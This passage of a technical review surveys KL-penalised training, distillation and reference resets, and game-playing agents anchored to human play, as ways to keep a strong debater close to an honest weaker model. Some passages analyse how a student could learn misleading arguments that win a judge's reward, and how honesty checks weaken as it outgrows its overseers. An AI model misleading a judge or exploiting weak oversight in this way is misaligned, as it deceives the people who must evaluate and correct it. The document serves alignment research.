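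Park and colleagues also tested KDRL, an existing method that combines reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. KDRL rewards the student while also training it to match the teacher, so it resembles a KL penalty with a weak reference more closely than the other methods do. The student averaged 44.0% on maths, compared with 38.7% for its teacher and 39.4% for a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. So a student that also receives a reward can surpass a teacher it is partly trained to match. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen under a permanent penalty, because the pressure to match the teacher gradually fell to zero during training. The teacher was also more accurate than the student at the start, so matching it helped at first.

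When they compared the methods on one AIME contest and two sets of puzzles, the results were less favourable to Direct-OPD than those of Feng and colleagues' own tests. The scores are percentages averaged over checkpoints.

| Method | Average over three tasks |
|---|---|
| 4B teacher | 44.0 |
| 8B student before training | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.4 |
| Plain distillation | 45.7 |
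| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 49.2 |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | 60.8 |

Direct-OPD did worse than copying the teacher. Park and colleagues used the original paper's settings for it, but Feng and colleagues had found that the best settings vary between pairs of models, so better tuning might have helped. Copying also had an advantage on these tasks because the teacher was much better than the untrained student. Unlike Direct-OPD and Yu and colleagues' method, On-Policy Reverse Distillation had the benefit of checked answers during the student's training.

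Park and colleagues' method also has weaknesses. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, there is no gradient to strengthen. This happened with a 1.7B student whose answers to the logic puzzles were mostly invalid. The student stayed below 20%, while plain distillation from an 8B teacher reached 40.5%. The weak model's change can also include side effects of training. On the Color Cube task, the 4B teacher had learned early on to write much shorter answers. The student learned to shorten its own at the expense of reasoning and levelled off at 52.5%. It reached 89.5% when the teacher's change was measured from a later checkpoint, after most of the shortening.

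### Using the weak model as a bad example

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the student learn from a teacher that is better at the task and uses a weaker model to show what to avoid. It trains on a token only if the student's probability for that token lies between the teacher's and the weaker model's, and differs from each by more than 5 percentage points.

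Add a strong teacher to the example that gives 17, 12 and 15 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student's 0.5 for 17 is between the strong teacher's 0.7 and the weak teacher's 0.2, so training reinforces 17. For 12, the student's 0.4 is between 0.2 and 0.7, but here the weak teacher has the higher probability, so training suppresses it. All three models agree on 15, and training ignores it. The loss at each position is

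loss = −Σ (student's probability) · tanh[ln(strong teacher's probability / weak teacher's probability)]

where the sum covers only the selected tokens. The tanh function keeps each weight between −1 and 1. It gives +0.85 for 17 and −0.85 for 12.

Hou and colleagues first tested whether such comparisons identify important tokens. Where the student's probability lay between the two teachers' probabilities, they had one of the teachers write four tokens at a time. Accuracy generally rose when the strong teacher wrote them and fell when the weak one did. They chose 50 problems that the weak teacher had failed in all eight attempts, so its tokens were unlikely to help.

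They then trained two students and counted how many of 173 contest problems each solved at least once in 16 attempts. The first student solved 77.5%, compared with 75.7% for its strong teacher and 75.1% for the best competing method, which solved four fewer problems than the student. The second student solved 65.3%, the same as its strong teacher, compared with 57.8% for the best competing method.

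These experiments also exposed a risk in dividing one model's probabilities by another's, since the result can be very large when the second model gives a token almost no probability. When Hou and colleagues used Yu and colleagues' method to train a Llama model to answer questions about a passage, the model began its answers with an invalid formatting token. The strong teacher gave that token a probability of 1.25% on average, but the constructed target gave it 71.1%. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 54.2% before training to 3.4%, or to 34.7% ignoring the formatting. Such unlikely tokens have little effect on Hou and colleagues' own method because of the required gap of 5 percentage points.

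A developer who trains the most capable model available wouldn't have a stronger model to use as the teacher. Without one, a token to which the weak model gives a higher probability than the student does could be either a mistake to avoid or a correction to learn. The method also uses the weak model to push the student away from certain tokens, whereas an anchor to an honest model is meant to pull the student toward that model's probabilities.

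### Why matching tokens may be worse than learning from weak labels

Token matching gives the student far more detail about the weak model than a soft label does. Comparing 32 tokens at each position of a 500-token answer gives the student 16,000 of the weak model's probabilities. Most of these concern ordinary wording, but together they give the student many more chances to learn how the weak model goes wrong. Limited data helped keep the weak-label students ahead of their supervisors, whereas with token matching each new answer adds many more of these comparisons.

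The sizes of the training signals can be calculated, and the papers measured how well distilled students performed. But the claim that the extra detail in token probabilities brings students down to the teacher's level is an inference, because none of these papers trained one student on a weak model's labels and another on the same model's token probabilities, then counted how many of the weak model's mistakes each learned. The misfit theorems don't settle the question either, because they describe students that can't copy the weak model exactly.

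The nearest comparison suggests that the difference may be small. Yu and colleagues tested both on-policy distillation and ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the same 4B expert. The student averaged 46.5% on maths and 58.7% on code with distillation, and 45.7% and 59.7% with fine-tuning. However, the expert was much better than the student at maths, so copying it mostly helped. The two methods might differ more when the teacher is worse than the student.

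Token matching could also be less harmful than it looks, because the weak model assigns its probabilities after processing everything the student has written so far. In the maths problem, the older model gives 17 only a 10% chance on its own, but it might give 17 a much higher probability at the end of a clear proof, because following a proof is often easier than finding one. Token matching would then do little to push the student toward 12 when it states its answer.

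This doesn't remove the penalty for disagreeing with the older model. Over the whole response, a student that always answers 17 still diverges from the older model by at least 2.30 nats. If almost none of this divergence comes from the final answer, the rest must come from earlier tokens, where the student chose steps that the older model would rarely have taken. Plain distillation doesn't reward those steps, so training gradually removes them. A student trained with a reward could keep them if they led to enough correct answers.

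## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving a weak reference

A reward can keep a strong student from falling to a weak model's level. How far it can do so depends on the penalty weight β, and can be calculated from the exact solution to the penalised objective. The experimental results are harder to apply to a weak reference, because nearly all the experiments anchor a model to an earlier version of itself.

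### The policy that scores highest

Take the reference's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

target = reference · exp(reward/β) / Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no policy scores higher than this target. Taking the logarithm of the target and averaging over the student's own responses gives

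KL(student || target) = KL(student || reference) − E[reward]/β + ln Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

E[reward] − β · KL(student || reference) = β · ln Z − β · KL(student || target)

The left side is the penalised objective. On the right, ln Z doesn't depend on the student, so the objective is highest when KL(student || target) is zero, that is, when the student matches the target exactly. The student's starting point doesn't appear in the solution, so a strong model and a weak one trained to the end with the same reward, β and reference should finish with the same probabilities, provided both can represent them.

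For a question with one right and one wrong answer, dividing the target's probability for the right answer by its probability for the wrong one removes Z. Taking logarithms leaves

log-odds of being right = reference's log-odds + reward difference / β

Suppose a judge gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The table shows how often the best policy is right.

| Reference's probability of the right answer | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
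|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96% |
| One in a million | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 2% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the maths example with β = 1, the best policy answers 17 about 23% of the time and scores 0.16, compared with 0.10 for copying the older model and −1.30 for always answering 17.

### Confident errors and missing answers

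A small β makes most differences between references unimportant. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 22,000, which is enough to make that answer likely if the reference gives it one chance in a thousand, but not one in a million. The transition is abrupt, and halving β to 0.05 raises the final probability of the one-in-a-million answer from 2% to 99.8%. The right answer becomes the more likely one roughly when β falls below 1 divided by ln(1/p), where p is the small probability that the reference gives it. For one in a million, that threshold is about 0.07.

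The reference's overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much it limits the student. Suppose one reference gives the right answer a probability of 30% on every question, while another is certain of the right answer on 30% of questions and gives it a one-in-a-million chance on the rest. Both are 30% accurate when they sample their answers. At β = 0.1, the student can be right over 99.9% of the time with the first reference but less than 32% of the time with the second, because the penalty keeps it from correcting most of the second reference's confident errors.

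Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be astronomically small. That is true of almost any long text, right or wrong, so the relevant quantity is the combined probability of all responses that end in the right answer. This combined probability can be tiny if the answer depends on several steps that the reference seldom takes. Suppose the only way to reach 17 is a proof with five difficult steps, and the older model takes each one 10% of the time. It then reaches 17 once in 100,000 attempts, and at β = 0.1 the best policy reaches it 18% of the time. A sixth step lowers this to 2%. With ten steps, the student is right at least half the time only if β is below about 0.043.

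At a low β, a reference with slightly less knowledge than the student therefore reduces accuracy very little, provided it spreads its probability over several answers where it lacks knowledge. A reference that lacks the ideas needed for a proof can eliminate nearly all of the accuracy. Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper bound on the gain, whereas this formula gives the exact optimum. Both describe only where training would end if it ran to completion.

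### Sound and unsound routes to the same answer

The penalty also affects which arguments the student uses. When two responses earn the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference. Suppose the older model reaches 17 by a sound proof 2% of the time and by a lucky mistake 8% of the time. If the judge checks only the final answer, the best policy at β = 0.1 almost always answers 17, but four out of five of its arguments are still faulty. If the judge reads the argument and gives the lucky mistake half a point instead of a full point, the share of sound proofs among the arguments that reach 17 rises to 97%.

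The same property makes the penalty useful for honesty. When an honest and a misleading response earn equal reward, the best policy keeps their relative probabilities under the reference, even when β is very small. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the reference restricted to responses that earn the reward, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Without the penalty, the filtered model and a policy that always gives the same rewarded response score equally on the objective.

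Real networks may not preserve these ratios. In an example from Dymetman, a reference gives half its probability to three correct outputs and half to two wrong ones. One student is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference's proportions among the correct outputs. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second student scores higher only when β is below about 0.064. The exact target would score higher than both, but some networks can't represent it. Dymetman argues that lowering β pushes such a network toward a handful of outputs that nearly always earn the reward.

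For a developer who wants an honest debater, the protection may therefore weaken faster than the formula predicts as β falls. The student could drop most of the older model's honest ways of arguing and keep the few that win most reliably.

### Success amplification under GRPO

Much reasoning training uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which rescales the reward. The student writes several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out how this changes the solution when each answer earns either 1 or 0. If the student is currently right with probability p, the rescaled difference between a right and a wrong answer is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so

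next log-odds = reference's log-odds + 1 / (β · √(p(1 − p)))

This leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, GRPO makes the reward at least twice as large relative to the penalty. A β of 1 under GRPO is therefore no stricter than a β of 0.5 with the raw reward.

Mroueh treats training as a series of rounds, each of which finds the best policy given the student's success rate in the previous round. When the older model, which has a 10% success rate, is both the starting point and the reference, and β = 1, the student's success rate rises to 76% in the first round, falls to 53% in the second and settles at about 45%, compared with 23% using the raw reward. When β = 0.5, the student's success rate keeps rising to almost 100%.

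Mroueh proves that training always settles at a higher success rate than the reference's, as long as the reference is sometimes right, and calls this success amplification. When the student starts as a copy of the reference, as it usually does, the result also guarantees that training improves the student. The guarantee is much less useful when the reference is weaker than the student. If a strong student starts out giving 17 a probability of 60%, the same formula with β at 1 lowers it to 45%, which is well above the older model's 10% but below where the student started.

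A strong student that can already answer a question will find the rewarded response quickly, even if the reference would almost never write it. This is an advantage over the models in the usual arrangement, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong and all the rewards are therefore equal. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts and writes 16 answers per question produces at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups.

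### A lower price on hard questions

A developer could also charge less for departures on questions that the reference seldom gets right. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at such a scheme while studying a different problem, the tendency of reinforcement learning to make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve without increasing the number it can solve at all. They considered training that rewards the model if at least one of k attempts is right, and proved that the best policy is the same as under the ordinary objective with a different β for each question:

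effective β = β / (k · (1 − p)^(k − 1))

where p is the trained model's final success rate on that question. When p is small, the effective β is close to β/k. When p is high, the effective β becomes much larger, so the model has less incentive to improve on easy questions.

With β at 0.1 and k at 4, the success rate on the one-in-a-million question rises from 2% to 31%. But on a question that the reference answers correctly half the time, the rate falls from over 99.9% to about 72%. This is a reasonable trade-off if the model gets four attempts, since it would solve the easier question 99% of the time and the harder one 78% of the time. It is less attractive in a debate, where the proposing model must commit to one answer.

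Matrenok and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, which they trained on MATH and tested on the 2026 AIME contest. Models trained with k above 1 usually gained less single-attempt accuracy than models trained the ordinary way, but they did better when allowed many attempts. To set the penalty for each question, the researchers first estimated the reference's success rate from a set of its answers. A developer with a weak reference could do the same to predict which answers the penalty would keep the model from learning, although this requires a way to tell which answers are right.

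### Experiments on beta and the strength of the reference

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) is an early study of these choices. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. It uses the exact solution above to turn the penalised objective into an ordinary loss on those pairs, so a developer needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, each serving as its own reference. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses with its own.

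| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text |

Both models did best at a β five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier projects, but got worse at values not far below that. The low values were necessary to overturn the reference's mistakes. Before training, Mistral-7B gave the better response the higher probability in only 43.5% of pairs. At β = 0.1, this share rose to just 49.5%, even though the model's implicitly learned reward ranked 71.8% of the pairs correctly. At β = 0.005, the share reached 70.4%, but the model also wrote worse responses.

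Liu and colleagues then tried stronger models as the reference. Mistral-7B scored 16.25 when it was its own reference and 20.25 when the reference was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 20.55 by itself. Llama-3-70B scored 34.40 by itself, but Mistral-7B reached only 15.37 with it as the reference. Tulu-2-7B rose from 10.46 to 11.17 with Llama-3-70B as its reference, but with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 it fell to 7.85, below its score before any training. The researchers suspect that a reference has to resemble the model it anchors, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. In both pairings that improved the score, the reference came from the same family as the student.

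The best β was 1.0 with a suitable stronger reference, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the model was its own reference, so a developer can keep a model closer to a better reference. By the same reasoning, a weaker reference would need an even smaller β, but Tulu-2-7B already produced degenerate text at 0.005. Liu and colleagues didn't test a weaker reference. If resemblance between the model and its reference matters as much as they suspect, an older model from a different family could be a poor anchor for reasons unrelated to how much it knows.

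*Pre-DPO* (2025) supports the finding that a better reference can help. It first optimises a model with DPO or a related method, then uses the trained model as the reference for a new round of training. On AlpacaEval 2, this added an average of 2.8 points to the plain win rate and 2.5 points to the win rate corrected for the judge's bias toward long responses.

### When the penalty starts to get in the way

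In longer training runs, a reference that began as the student's equal can become weak, because the student improves and the reference doesn't. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours, with β at only 0.0001. They found the penalty could still come to dominate the loss, and the student then changed less and less.

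To fix this, they reset the reference whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. They replaced it with a recent copy of the student and restarted the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks past updates. The first of eight training runs ended with unstable training and declining scores. The second kept the same setup after a reset, and scores rose again. By the end of training, accuracy had risen by 14.7 points on maths, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains can't be attributed to resets alone, since later runs also added data, changed the reward and lengthened the text that the model could process. Even the second run combined a new reference with a restarted optimizer.

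It is surprising that so small a penalty could matter at all. With a reward difference of 1 and β at 0.0001, the exact solution adds 10,000 to the log-odds, so the best policy would have almost nothing to do with the reference. One possible explanation is the way the program estimates KL from the tokens that the student writes. For each token, the estimate is

(reference's probability / student's probability) − ln(reference's probability / student's probability) − 1

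This estimate is correct on average, but individual values can be enormous. If the student writes a token that is 10,000 times as probable under the reference, the estimate for that token is about 9,990 nats, which gives a penalty of about 1 even with this β. A weak reference would produce more of these spikes if it gave high probability to mistakes that the student rarely makes.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several values of β under more controlled conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems without a penalty until its score on AIME 2024 peaked. After that, its reward on the training problems kept rising while its AIME score fell. They then went back to the peak version, made it the reference and continued training with a penalty. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the model improved briefly and then declined. With β at 1.0, it stayed stable but stopped improving.

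They also measured KL in both directions. Raising β reduced reverse KL sharply, but forward KL much less. The student avoided text to which the reference assigned low probability, as the penalty requires, but it also stopped producing many of the reference's solutions. This is roughly what Dymetman predicts for a network that can't match the target.

ARMOR, their alternative, drops the penalty and adds one correct answer written by the reference to each group of the student's answers. It also trains a mixture of the student and the reference instead of the student alone. Starting from the peak, ARMOR raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 37.1% to 43.0%, and a second model's, Qwen3-8B, from 37.0% to 48.1%. The researchers chose checkpoints by AIME 2024 score, which may inflate these results, but both models also improved on two other contests. Resetting the reference every 80, 120 or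 160 steps worked better than keeping it fixed.

ARMOR would be difficult to use with a reference much weaker than the student. It trains only on questions for which the reference has produced a correct answer, so it would skip the problems where the student has the most to add. On the other problems, the student would learn from the reference's correct answers and not from its mistakes, whereas a KL penalty can't separate the two.

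### Training without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the penalty. Matrenok and colleagues describe GRPO without it as common practice when a program can check the answers. DAPO, which Huang and colleagues used as their baseline, also omits it. Developers who keep the penalty often make it very small. For example, DeepSeek-R1 used a β of 0.001, according to Huang and colleagues.

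Removing the penalty often makes little difference to accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with and without it and found only a small gap under every algorithm it tried. Without the penalty, GRPO raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 41.5% to 54.0%. The paper attributes the small gap to the model not moving very far from its starting point anyway. If so, the result doesn't tell us much about cases where the student is already far from the reference.

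There are also arguments for keeping the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the case for dropping it applies mostly to models that have only been pretrained, which have to change a lot to become good at reasoning. NVIDIA's model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, and the researchers found that a small penalty kept training stable and the model's answers diverse. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) says the penalty hinders a student that needs to move far from the reference, but warns that removing it is often unwise, because a language model chooses among a vast number of possible texts and few of them earn a reward.

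A developer who anchors a debater to an honest model has a different aim from these researchers, so evidence that models stay accurate without the penalty isn't a reason for the developer to remove it.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

Almost all of this evidence comes from models anchored to earlier versions of themselves. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) both describe this as the usual arrangement. The exceptions in Liu and colleagues' study and in *Pre-DPO* used stronger references.

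Huang and colleagues came closest to testing a weaker reference. Before choosing the peak version of their model as the reference, they tried the original base model, which was worse at the task, and performance deteriorated rapidly. They mention this in one sentence, without scores or a value of β, so it is hard to know what went wrong. The exact solution predicts a decline at a high β if the reference is weak enough, but almost none at a low β, where the training process would be the more likely cause. The base model was also an earlier version of the same network, not a smaller model with less knowledge.

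Published experiments in which a strong language model learns from a reward while a fixed, smaller model serves as the reference are hard to find, if any exist. The closest experiments, in on-policy distillation, either used no reward or phased out the pull toward the teacher. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing models and maths problems with known answers. They would estimate the small model's success rate on each problem, calculate the accuracy that the training objective's exact solution allows at several values of β, and compare it with the strong model's accuracy. They would also need a control in which the strong model is its own reference, to separate the effect of a weak reference from that of a penalty in general.

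Results for self-anchored models may not carry over to a strong model with a weak reference. A model that serves as its own reference starts with a KL divergence of zero and is penalized only for what it changes. A strong model with a weak reference incurs a penalty from the first step, mostly for its wording. If the two models differ by 0.5 nats per token, a 500-token argument starts with a divergence of 250 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 25, while the reward is at most 1. The student could therefore gain far more by imitating the weak model's style than by finding the right answer. In principle it can do both, because the optimum consists of correct arguments in the weak model's style. The formula for the optimum doesn't show whether training finds these arguments or loses the strong model's reasoning along with its wording.

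### Resetting a reference chosen for its honesty

Resets improve accuracy by removing the old reference, but this is a problem if the developer chose that reference because it was honest. After the first reset, the penalty keeps the student close to what it was at the most recent reset. If the student had learned to mislead the judge by then, the penalty discourages it from returning to honesty.

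The exact solution also gives the effect of several resets. The first stage of training multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(reward/β). If the result becomes the next reference, the second stage multiplies them by the same factor again. After n complete stages,

log-odds of being right = original reference's log-odds + n · reward difference / β

Training for n stages is therefore equivalent to a single stage with β divided by n. Starting from the older model's 10%, with β at 1, the probability of answering 17 rises to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94% over five stages. Each stage makes a moderate change, but after five stages the original reference has only a fifth of its nominal weight. The same compounding affects any misleading argument that receives a slightly higher reward than an honest one. If the original reference uses such an argument 1% of the time and the judge scores it half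 a point higher, its frequency reaches 11% after five stages and 60% after ten.

A developer could test each new version of the student for honesty before making it the reference. That would work for a while, but the tests would become less reliable as the student learned things its overseers can't check. This problem was the reason for choosing an older model as the reference.

Another option is to use two penalties, one for leaving a recent version of the student and one for leaving the honest model, and to reset only the first. Let their coefficients be β₁ and β₂. The best policy at each stage is then proportional to

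recent^(β₁/(β₁ + β₂)) · honest^(β₂/(β₁ + β₂)) · exp(reward/(β₁ + β₂))

where "recent" and "honest" are the probabilities that the two references give to a response. If the developer keeps resetting the recent reference until the student no longer changes, the two become equal, and the equation simplifies to

student ∝ honest · exp(reward/β₂)

This is the solution for a single penalty with the honest model as the reference. The recent reference limits how much the student changes in each stage, while β₂ alone determines its final policy. Resets would no longer weaken the anchor to the honest model, but they wouldn't raise the student's final accuracy. If the honest model gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance and β₂ is 0.1, the trained student is still right only 2% of the time.

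## Game-playing systems held near weaker human play

Researchers have used game-playing programs to test whether a system can become much better than a fixed, weaker reference while being penalized for deviating from it. Language model researchers mostly haven't tested this. In several projects, the reference was a network trained to imitate human players. The finished systems beat it easily and, at some settings, still played much like people. The rules of the game decided who won, so the systems couldn't win by fooling a judge.

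The researchers wanted programs that were both strong and human-like. Programs that learned by playing themselves had long surpassed people at chess and Go, but people found their moves hard to understand. Networks trained to imitate people made more human-like moves but were weaker. Maia, a family of chess networks, predicted human moves well, but the version that imitated players rated 1900 to 1999 played below that level in all but the fastest games.

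### Penalised search in chess and Go

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the imitation networks as they were and added search, which means looking ahead before each move. Their program played out possible continuations from the current position, at each step choosing the move with the highest value of

estimated value + c · human probability · √(total tries) / (tries of this move + 1)

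The imitation network supplied the human probability for each move. Early on, the program therefore tried the moves that people often play, and it tried an unusual move many times only if its estimated value was high. After 50 playouts, the program chose each move with probability proportional to how often it had tried it.

This is a standard method called Monte Carlo tree search. Its formula doesn't include a KL divergence, but Jacob and colleagues explain that the method approximately maximises the estimated value minus λ · KL(reference || search policy), which is a forward KL penalty. The coefficient λ corresponds to β and increases with c. With 50 playouts, λ is about c/7, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

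The table shows, as percentages, how often each program's top choice matched the move a person had played and how often it beat the imitation network without search. The chess figures are for the strongest Maia network, and the Go figures are for a network trained on professional games.

| λ | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: games won | Go: moves predicted | Go: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2 | – | 57.8 | – |
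| 1.43 | 53.6 | 72.2 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| 0.71 | 54.0 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 80.5 |
| 0.29 | 54.3 | 88.0 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| 0.14 | 53.8 | 92.2 | 58.1 | 94.6 |
| 0.07 | 52.4 | 94.4 | 57.1 | 96.4 |

Lowering the penalty always made the program stronger, but it gained a lot even under the heaviest penalty. Part of that gain probably came from avoiding poor moves that the imitation network picked only by chance. When both sides played less randomly, the chess program with the heaviest penalty won 62.4% of games instead of 72.2%.

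At most settings, search also made the program better at predicting human moves. People plan ahead, and the imitation network had apparently not learned to plan as well as they do. The improvement was larger for stronger players and slower games. For players rated 1900 to 1999, it rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to 2.2 points in the slowest games. The reference was an imperfect copy of human play, so a program could move away from it and match human play more closely.

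### Penalised search in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and usually need each other's help to win. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. Everyone moves at the same time, which rules out ordinary tree search. Jacob and colleagues wrote an algorithm, piKL-hedge, in which every player maximises its expected reward minus λ times the reverse KL from the human reference, as an anchored debater would. On each turn, the program draws up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation network. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how each combination of actions would turn out. The program then simulates the turn 512 times. Each player gradually shifts toward the actions that have done well, but an action that people rarely choose needs a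 higher value to get the same probability as a common one. The program plays the average of its policies over these simulations.

A player as strong as the imitation network would score 14.3% against six copies of it. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored about 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the program averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best search without a penalty and 7.9% for the imitation network. Its lead over search without a penalty could be chance, unlike its lead over the imitation network.

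In chess and Go, the penalty for departing from human play made programs weaker. In Diplomacy, a light penalty seems to have made them somewhat stronger, presumably because a program that expects the other players to behave like people predicts them better.

### Training with a fixed human reference

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same penalty during training. An earlier program, DORA, had learned Diplomacy from self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself.

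The new program also learned by playing itself, but it ran the penalised search for all seven players on every turn. The reference was an imitation network trained on about 46,000 online games. One network learned to predict the actions the search favoured, and another the final scores. The next games used the updated networks, so the search kept improving while the human reference stayed fixed. The penalty therefore affected the networks through their training targets, not as a term in their loss.

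Bakhtin and colleagues also stopped using a single value of λ and instead drew one at random for each simulated player. Suppose the human reference gives move A a 90% probability and move B 10%, and B is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, a simulated player chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it does so 94% of the time, and with λ at 0.0001, almost always. A program that used only the highest value would underestimate good opponents, while one that used only the lowest would rely on other players finding moves that people often miss.

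The agent, Diplodocus, had two versions. Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. During play, both modelled the other players with λ values up to 0.1 but chose their own moves with λ at 0.0001, except on the opening turn, when they used 0.01.

A λ of 0.0001 hardly restrains the agent's own choices. The human reference influenced Diplodocus mainly through its training and its predictions of other players. The agent's success therefore doesn't show that a strong penalty on a player's own moves does little harm to its play. The earlier search results with λ at 0.1 are better evidence for that.

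### The tournament and the drift from human play

Sixty-two people took part in a tournament of 200 games, each with six people and one agent whose identity they didn't know. Four agents played 50 games each. Diplodocus-High came first by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of the opposition, with an average score of 27%. A person came second, and Diplodocus-Low came third with 26%. BRBot, trained to exploit the imitation network's play, came sixth with 23%, and DORA came 32nd of 43 ranked players with 13%.

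The standard error on both Diplodocus scores was 4 points. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't conclusively show that Diplodocus outplays the best people or BRBot. The tournament does suggest that the agents played at expert level for that group. They also beat BRBot by about 10 points in separate games among programs, where the error was much smaller. Three experts reviewed anonymised games, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed on which, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

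In the result most relevant to debate, agents trained without a human anchor played less like people as training continued. One of them, DNVI, had started from the imitation network, so starting from human play wasn't enough to keep an agent's play humanlike. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

### One changed move in ten

A student can stay close to a weak reference and still beat it if a few moves decide the game. The KL divergence over a whole game is the sum of the divergences at each move, averaged over the games the student plays.

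Suppose a game lasts ten moves and the reference plays nine of them as well as anyone could. On the seventh move, only one option wins, and the reference chooses it 5% of the time. A student that copies the reference throughout wins 5% of its games. Another student copies the reference on nine moves and always chooses the winning option on the seventh:

| | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| Moves 1 to 6 | 0 |
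| Move 7 | ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00 |
| Moves 8 to 10 | 0 |
| Whole game | 3.00 |

This student wins every game, even though its probabilities match the reference's on nine moves out of ten. If a win is worth 1 and β is 0.1, its score after the penalty is 0.70, compared with 0.05 for copying the reference. Nobody has to specify which move matters, because the penalty for a departure of a given size is the same on every move, but only a departure on move 7 increases the reward. The best policy therefore copies the reference on every other move.

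One move can change the result of a whole game, whereas correcting the answer to one of many unrelated questions adds only one right answer. But the penalty for unlikely moves adds up if a win requires several of them, as it does for a proof with several difficult steps.

The chess and Diplomacy results fit this explanation, since the programs won far more often while predicting human moves as accurately as before. But prediction accuracy doesn't show which moves changed, so many small improvements could also have contributed.

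### Driving with an anchor that usually fails

A more recent test, in simulated driving, used a much weaker reference model. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play. A driver received 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers also penalised it for departing from a fixed network that imitated human drivers, and varied how much human driving that network had learned from.

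The table shows the percentage of trips each driver completed without colliding or leaving the road, while all other traffic followed recorded human paths. The last column counts collisions that were the trained driver's fault.

| Human data for the anchor | Anchor alone | Trained driver | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 minutes | 24.2 | 94.1 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 37.1 | 96.8 | 0.7 |
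| 3 hours | 53.8 | 97.3 | 0.6 |
| 30 hours | 66.6 | 97.6 | 0.8 |

A driver anchored to a network that failed on most trips still completed nearly all of its own trips. The weakest anchor lowered the completion rate by 2.6 points compared with no anchor. The 30-minute anchor did not change the rate and cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the driver left the road somewhat more often. The anchored drivers also took longer to finish and stayed farther from other cars.

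An anchor can fail on most trips even if it is right at almost every step. A recorded scene lasts nine seconds, or 90 steps. If a serious mistake were equally likely at each step, a 1.1% chance per step would reduce the completion rate to 37%. A driver that avoided every such mistake and otherwise copied the anchor would diverge from it by ln(1/0.37), or about 1 nat of reverse KL, over the whole trip. The actual experiment penalised forward KL, so this calculation only illustrates how small the divergence between a bad driver and a good one may be. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't know exactly how training corrects the anchor's mistakes.

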